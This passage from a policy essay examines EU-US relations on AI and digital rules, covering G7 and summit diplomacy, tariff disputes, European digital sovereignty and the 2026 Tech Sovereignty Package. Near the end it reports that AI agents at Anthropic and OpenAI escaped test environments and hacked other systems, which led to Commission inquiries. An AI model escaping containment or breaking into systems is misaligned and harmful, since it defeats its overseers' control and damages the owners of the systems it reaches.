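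The code is voluntary, and for its first year the public had no regular way to see who was following it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer the same questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies, but nobody audits the answers or penalises a company for leaving the scheme.

Burwell warned in October 2024 that if Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he would put distance between Washington and the G7, along with others that wanted to limit some uses of AI. He did revoke it, but the United States did not leave the Hiroshima process. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders still named the process's "Friends Group", a wider circle of supporting countries, among the ways to help developing countries use AI, and they attached a roadmap for AI adoption to the same text. Bitter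 (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, counts 47 percent of the leaders' commitments that year as digital. Burwell was right that Washington would move away from constraints on AI, but it did not distance itself from the G7's work on AI as such, and the group's own emphasis moved from restraint to adoption.

### Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

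A separate series of AI summits that included countries outside the G7 began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United States, the EU and China signed a declaration there on AI risks. Burwell's October 2024 essay does not discuss these summits. Her Atlantic Council colleagues Mark Boris Andrijanič and Nicole Lawler, reporting from Bletchley, found wide support for a "risk-based" approach but no agreement on what that meant. They questioned whether risks from the most advanced models deserved priority over disinformation and biased algorithms, and wanted a developing country to host a later summit.

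At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States and the EU signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI and agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining when they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. The promise was voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The EU's code of practice also calls for signatories to its safety chapter to write one.

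The United States and the EU disagreed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The EU signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the United States did sign, joining China and dozens of other countries in endorsing a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The EU endorsed it too, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). India was the first host from the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*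 (2026).

The signatures are weak evidence of convergence. The United States refused to sign the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi text, but neither decision changed its obligations.

The network of AI safety institutes has proved more durable. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a mission centred on innovation, but kept it in the network alongside the EU. The network dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The German Marshall Fund commentary recommends using the network for transatlantic talks and advises Europeans to talk about cybersecurity, child protection or catastrophic risk instead of "AI safety". It also suggests that the EU's AI Office talk directly to the agencies that enforce the California and New York laws. Unlike federal officials,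 these state officials have binding rules to compare with the AI Act.

### Evian and the search for a new channel

Access to American models drew more attention than safety rules at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026. Days earlier the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the company had to suspend them for all customers. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported President Emmanuel Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off.

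The Evian summit's organisers had given up on a joint communiqué beforehand to avoid exposing differences between the United States and its allies, and published nine thematic texts instead, according to Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026). In the economic text, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the G7 leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks, and the group's cyber experts to share more information about the most advanced models, "as appropriate". The statement does not mention the Hiroshima process. Bitter reports that the leaders also agreed on "common standards" for assessing AI models, a goal much like that of the Joint Roadmap three and a half years earlier.

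A bilateral successor to the TTC has been slow to appear. On 1 April 2026 the Commission said it was talking to Washington about a digital dialogue, but a spokesperson called EU legislation "non-negotiable", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. The same day Jacob Helberg, a visiting US under secretary of state, complained of the AI Act's "stifling effect". Crofts and Hirst (2026), in *EU says US tech talks will ‘clarify’ approach not meddle in enforcement*, report that officials ruled out a joint committee on enforcement cases. The plan resembles Burwell's talks on implementation and has the same difficulty, because the EU mainly wants to explain its laws while the United States wants to loosen them.

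In May the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still calling on the two governments to start the digital dialogue (*Adoption of EU-US Trade Deal and Launch of EU-US Digital Dialogue*, 2026). In April, Calcara and Meyers thought a grand agreement on AI was out of reach and recommended regular talks, even informal ones, so that each side could at least avoid surprising the other. The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models came two months later.

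It is unclear whether the digital dialogue has since begun meeting regularly. Officials have kept talking when they needed to. A Commission executive vice-president raised the Anthropic ban in Washington the week after Evian, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, and Virkkunen was discussing pre-release testing with other G7 members in September. Burwell cautioned in 2022 that officials who rely on such contacts deal with whatever is urgent, without a sustained plan for reaching any particular goal.

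## Tariffs and digital sovereignty under the second Trump administration

A month before the 2024 election, Burwell predicted that a second Trump administration would withdraw Biden's AI order and resist any further constraints on technology companies, including rules on labelling AI-generated content or restricting fake videos. She expected the EU to respond by enforcing its own rules more strictly, "especially against US companies", because Europeans already thought American firms were under-regulated.

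Trump did revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and Burwell was mostly right that he would resist new limits. He tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the safety promises he obtained from AI companies in 2026 are voluntary. But he did accept one restriction on fake videos when he signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them.

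Her prediction about European enforcement is harder to judge. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. It fined Google €2.95 billion under older competition law that September, and in December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content. The Commission had opened all four cases before Trump returned to office, so his policies cannot have prompted them. Ireland's privacy regulator also fined Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million in May 2025. Meanwhile, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Europe kept enforcing its platform laws under American pressure, but there is little sign that looser American rules made it stricter.

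Burwell also warned that a Trump administration might treat European content rules as censorship. In December 2025, the administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act.

### A series of deals

When Burwell published *The art of the transatlantic deal* in March 2025, Trump had already announced new tariffs on steel and aluminium. She argued that the EU could no longer assume a strategic partnership in which the United States protected it, and that it should work out its own interests and pursue them through one deal after another. She told European leaders not to treat Trump as an aberration, because she expected nationalist and isolationist politics to remain strong in America for years.

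The opening deal Burwell proposed was mainly about goods. Both sides would hold off on new tariffs while they negotiated. The EU would cut its tariff on American cars from 10 percent to the US level of 2.5 percent and promise to buy more American gas and weapons. She conceded that the EU might give more than it got, but it was going to buy the gas and weapons anyway. Later deals could cover critical minerals, digital trade and relief from European rules on deforestation and corporate supply chains.

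Burwell's proposed deals do not include AI rules. She mentions AI only to say that the two sides might be too far apart on it for productive talks unless they first pledged to narrow their differences. Five months earlier, she had counted convergence on AI among the TTC's biggest successes.

Burwell was more hopeful about digital trade. A basic agreement would settle practical matters such as the requirements for electronic invoices, and could also restrict transfers of personal data to certain countries. The United States had long defended free data flows against European privacy rules, but under Biden it began restricting transfers to China and other rivals. European regulators were starting to worry about the same transfers, which gave the two sides common ground.

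Burwell did not expect the TTC to return. The Biden administration had accepted the EU's proposal for it partly to affirm the importance of the relationship, she wrote, and the Trump administration had no such ambition. It was unlikely to spend so much of several cabinet members' time on a similar body. She expected three kinds of talks instead:

- Working-level talks would deal with a single issue and probably end once officials had resolved it.
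- Established technical dialogues, such as the one on financial regulation, would continue with a narrower scope. She doubted that the dialogue on competition in technology had much of a future while Trump was criticising European fines.
- Separate political dialogues on subjects such as energy, China and cybersecurity would bring cabinet members and commissioners together about once a year. Officials might use the cybersecurity dialogue to raise other technology issues that could not sustain a forum of their own.

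Contacts over AI have mostly resembled the single-issue talks, as when the Commission went to Washington to discuss the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. But Burwell's scheme still needs someone to connect the issues, as the broad council she proposed in 2021 was meant to do.

### What the 2025 agreement settled

*From Trade Skirmishes to Trade War?* (Young, 2026) describes the EU's approach as accommodation rather than confrontation. Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached an agreement at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The statement contained much of what Burwell had suggested. The EU would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, buy more American energy and weapons, and address complaints about its deforestation and supply-chain rules. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion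 of American AI chips.

Burwell had wanted a deal to prevent new tariffs, but the United States kept a tariff of up to 15 percent on most European goods. The statement also did not settle the digital dispute. Burwell and Propp note that it did not mention the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act or the taxes that several European countries levy on digital services.

Four days later Trump threatened further tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he said were designed to harm American technology. He also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, which the EU had just said it would buy. Euronews (2025) quoted Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "Appeasement has barely lasted a week." In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to the removal of EU digital rules.

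Burwell had anticipated this pattern. She wrote in March that no deal would restore the old partnership, and that the calculation of Europe's value to the United States would "begin again the next day". A series of deals is worth less to the EU if Washington can reopen each one to ask for something else. She also advised the EU to show that it could impose costs on the United States, which it was much more reluctant to do.

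The Turnberry agreement came under further strain in 2026. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs, and he replaced them with a temporary surcharge. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, concluded that the surcharge breached the agreement because it raised duties on European goods above the 15 percent maximum. In late June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

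In July his administration announced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on sixty trading partners. The Atlantic Council's *What to know about Trump's newest global tariffs* (2026) describes them as much more legally durable because they rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows the United States to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unreasonable or discriminatory, so it suits disputes over digital rules. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said that new Section 301 investigations would examine discrimination against American technology companies. Burwell and Propp had pointed out in January that the administration could easily revive its Section 301 investigations of digital taxes.

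### Why Europe wants its own technology

Burwell and Propp argued in their January 2026 report that American hostility was accelerating Europe's search for digital sovereignty. Definitions of the term vary, but the aim is to make Europe less dependent on foreign digital companies and better able to set its own rules. The idea predates Trump. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance alarmed Europeans in 2013, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them more aware of other vulnerabilities. Until recently, though, most EU member states hesitated to discriminate against American suppliers.

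Burwell and Propp's evidence that this was changing includes Trump's threats over digital rules, his administration's brief suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and reports that it had threatened to cut off the country's access to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Europeans began to fear a "kill switch", an order from Washington that would make American cloud companies stop serving Europe. Microsoft responded in April 2025 by promising to fight any such order in court.

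Europe would struggle to replace these suppliers. Burwell and Propp cite a European Parliament estimate that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In 2021 three American companies supplied 65 percent of the EU's cloud market, and European companies less than 16 percent. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded in 2024 that it was too late for the EU to develop systematic challengers to the big American cloud providers.

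The EU has to choose between building everything itself and relying on partners it trusts. Supporters of a "Eurostack" want European companies to provide every layer of digital infrastructure, from cables to software. They think European firms could catch up with time and support. Opponents fear that Europe would be stuck with inferior services, particularly in cloud computing and AI, and that protected companies would never learn to compete abroad.

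Suppose a French ministry wants a cloud service to run an AI system that handles tax records. It could require the supplier to keep the data in Europe and limit who can see it, which an American company could do. Or it could require European ownership, which would exclude the American company whatever precautions it took. The case for the stricter rule is that the US CLOUD Act lets American investigators order a provider to hand over data stored in Europe.

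Burwell and Propp think ownership rules are rarely worthwhile because they can exclude the most capable and secure supplier. They would rather deal with the CLOUD Act through a US-EU agreement on access to electronic evidence. This is sensible, but it depends on a US government that Europeans have come to distrust, and the Trump administration has paused the negotiations.

### AI and the seven guidelines

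Burwell and Propp treat AI mainly as an industry Europe wants to build. Its enormous demand for data centres has intensified the argument over who should run Europe's cloud. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI through its InvestAI programme, but Burwell and Propp are unsure that enough private investors will join. They describe EU plans to make more data available for AI development and mention the proposed delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. They do not examine the Act's duties, compare them with American policy, or revisit Burwell's 2024 claim that the US and EU were converging on AI.

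They finish with seven guidelines, which they address mainly to the EU:

- Balance security against competitiveness. Europe should rarely settle for a more expensive and less capable product just because a European company makes it.
- Tone down the rhetoric. Washington should accept Europe's right to regulate its own market, while Europeans should recognise that threats of broad restrictions discourage investment.
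- Negotiate legal frameworks, such as the agreement on electronic evidence, that reduce the need for protective rules.
- Identify trusted vendors. NATO membership might be a suitable test for cybersecurity providers, and the G7, with its AI principles and code of conduct, could be a starting point for compatible rules.
- Limit sovereignty requirements to areas where a failure would have consequences across society and the economy.
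- Match the type of requirement to the risk. They recommend studying FedRAMP, the American system that certifies cloud companies, including foreign ones, at three levels of security.
- Apply the requirements consistently, so that member states do not add unwarranted restrictions.

### The dispute over discrimination

The American government complains that European rules target American companies. In December 2025 Greer accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives". There is some evidence of intent. Burwell and Propp name Andreas Schwab, a member of the European Parliament, among the policymakers who spoke openly about countering the dominance of American firms. They also report that European banks wanted to keep the largest platforms, most of them American, out of a new scheme for sharing financial data.

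European officials reply that every government may regulate its own market. "We set our own regulations," von der Leyen said in September 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Trump squares off with Brussels over its digital rulebook* reports the officials' argument that the rules protect people from illegal content and keep AI from violating fundamental rights. The Commission also investigates Chinese companies. The article puts the annual US services trade surplus with the EU at $88.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Europe has shut out American companies.

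Some Europeans object to how the United States makes its demand as well as to the demand itself. Reinhard Bütikofer of CEPA said there was no basis for a conversation if Washington denounced every European regulation as an unfair tax on Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025). In the Centre for European Reform's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026), Aslak Berg argues that such tariff threats would make access to the American market depend on "compliance with US preferences", a precedent he thinks the EU cannot accept.

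The American case against the AI Act is weak because the act gives a developer in Paris the same obligations as one in San Francisco. Its rules for the most powerful models affect American companies most because those companies build most of the models sold in Europe, but this unequal effect does not prove discrimination. Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations* observes that the EU also sees regulation as leverage in case trade negotiations fail, so Europe's motives are not purely protective.

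Rules that favour European suppliers are easier to call discriminatory, and the Biden administration also raised objections to them. In 2024, its trade representative's office questioned whether proposed ownership limits for cloud providers were consistent with the EU's obligations under a World Trade Organization agreement on government purchasing. But the United States itself restricts the ownership of companies that handle classified defence material, so the disagreement is about how far such rules should reach.

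### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission responded on 3 June 2026 with its Tech Sovereignty Package. Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* explains that the package is meant to strengthen Europe in semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. It includes two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. Burwell and Propp had expected the cloud and AI law to make it easier to build data centres and give start-ups more computing power, but also to set conditions for cloud providers that could keep out foreign companies.

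American business sees the package as a step towards exclusion. Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce complains in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (2026) that Europe is moving to "wall off" American firms from sensitive cloud work. AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, accepts in *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) that Europe has legitimate concerns about dependence but warns of legal uncertainty and fragmentation. But Eurostack's supporters found the plans too timid, according to CEPA's *Code War*. Virkkunen said the Commission was looking for European alternatives to 100 services.

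By Burwell and Propp's guidelines, limits confined to sensitive work would be easier to defend than a general preference for European suppliers, especially if trusted American companies could still qualify. The Parliament and the Council can amend both laws, as the Belfer Center points out, so it remains open whether they will judge suppliers by ownership or by trust. Burwell and Propp were due to discuss EU-US digital policy again at a Dublin event before Ireland took over the Council presidency in July 2026. The IIEA's announcement, *Transatlantic Tech Policy Turbulence*, gives the topic but no new position from Burwell, so her January report remains the best guide to her thinking on sovereignty.

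The package supports Burwell and Propp's argument that Europe is seeking independence, but it is weaker evidence that Trump caused this. Von der Leyen had asked Virkkunen to prepare a cloud and AI development act in September 2024, before the American election, and Draghi's report on Europe's poor competitiveness appeared the same month. Burwell and Propp claim that American hostility sped up an existing effort, and later evidence supports them. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), finds that distrust between the two sides grew during 2026. Scott identifies Trump's attempt to annex Greenland early that year as a turning point for European officials. The dispute that most damaged trust therefore had nothing to do with digital rules, and concessions on those rules would probably not restore that trust.

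Washington banned foreign access to Anthropic's models within two weeks of the package. The ban came too late to have prompted the proposals, but it showed that the fear of a kill switch now applied to AI. It also showed a limit of the Commission's plan, since more data centres would help European developers but would not give Europe an equivalent model if Washington cut off access to one.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the new Congress

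The Commission may soon test Burwell's enforcement forecast on AI itself. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

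Formal investigations would fit Burwell's prediction of tougher enforcement against American firms, but not the reason she gave for it. The reported trigger was safety incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026. Its response to a European developer whose agents had done the same would be a better test of whether it treats companies equally. In Washington, an investigation could still look like another case of Europe pursuing American companies, particularly if it led to a fine.

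The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections may not ease this conflict much. They take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and Section 301 lets his administration impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress. The German Marshall Fund's *Tricks of the Trade* argues that midterm elections do not restrain his use of tariffs, and predicts that he will turn next to the regulatory disputes that the Turnberry agreement deferred.

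Trump will have left office before many of the measures in Europe's package are due to take effect, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. A friendlier successor would inherit European purchasing rules written in a period of distrust, and the Biden administration's objections in 2024 suggest that a Democratic president would dislike them too.
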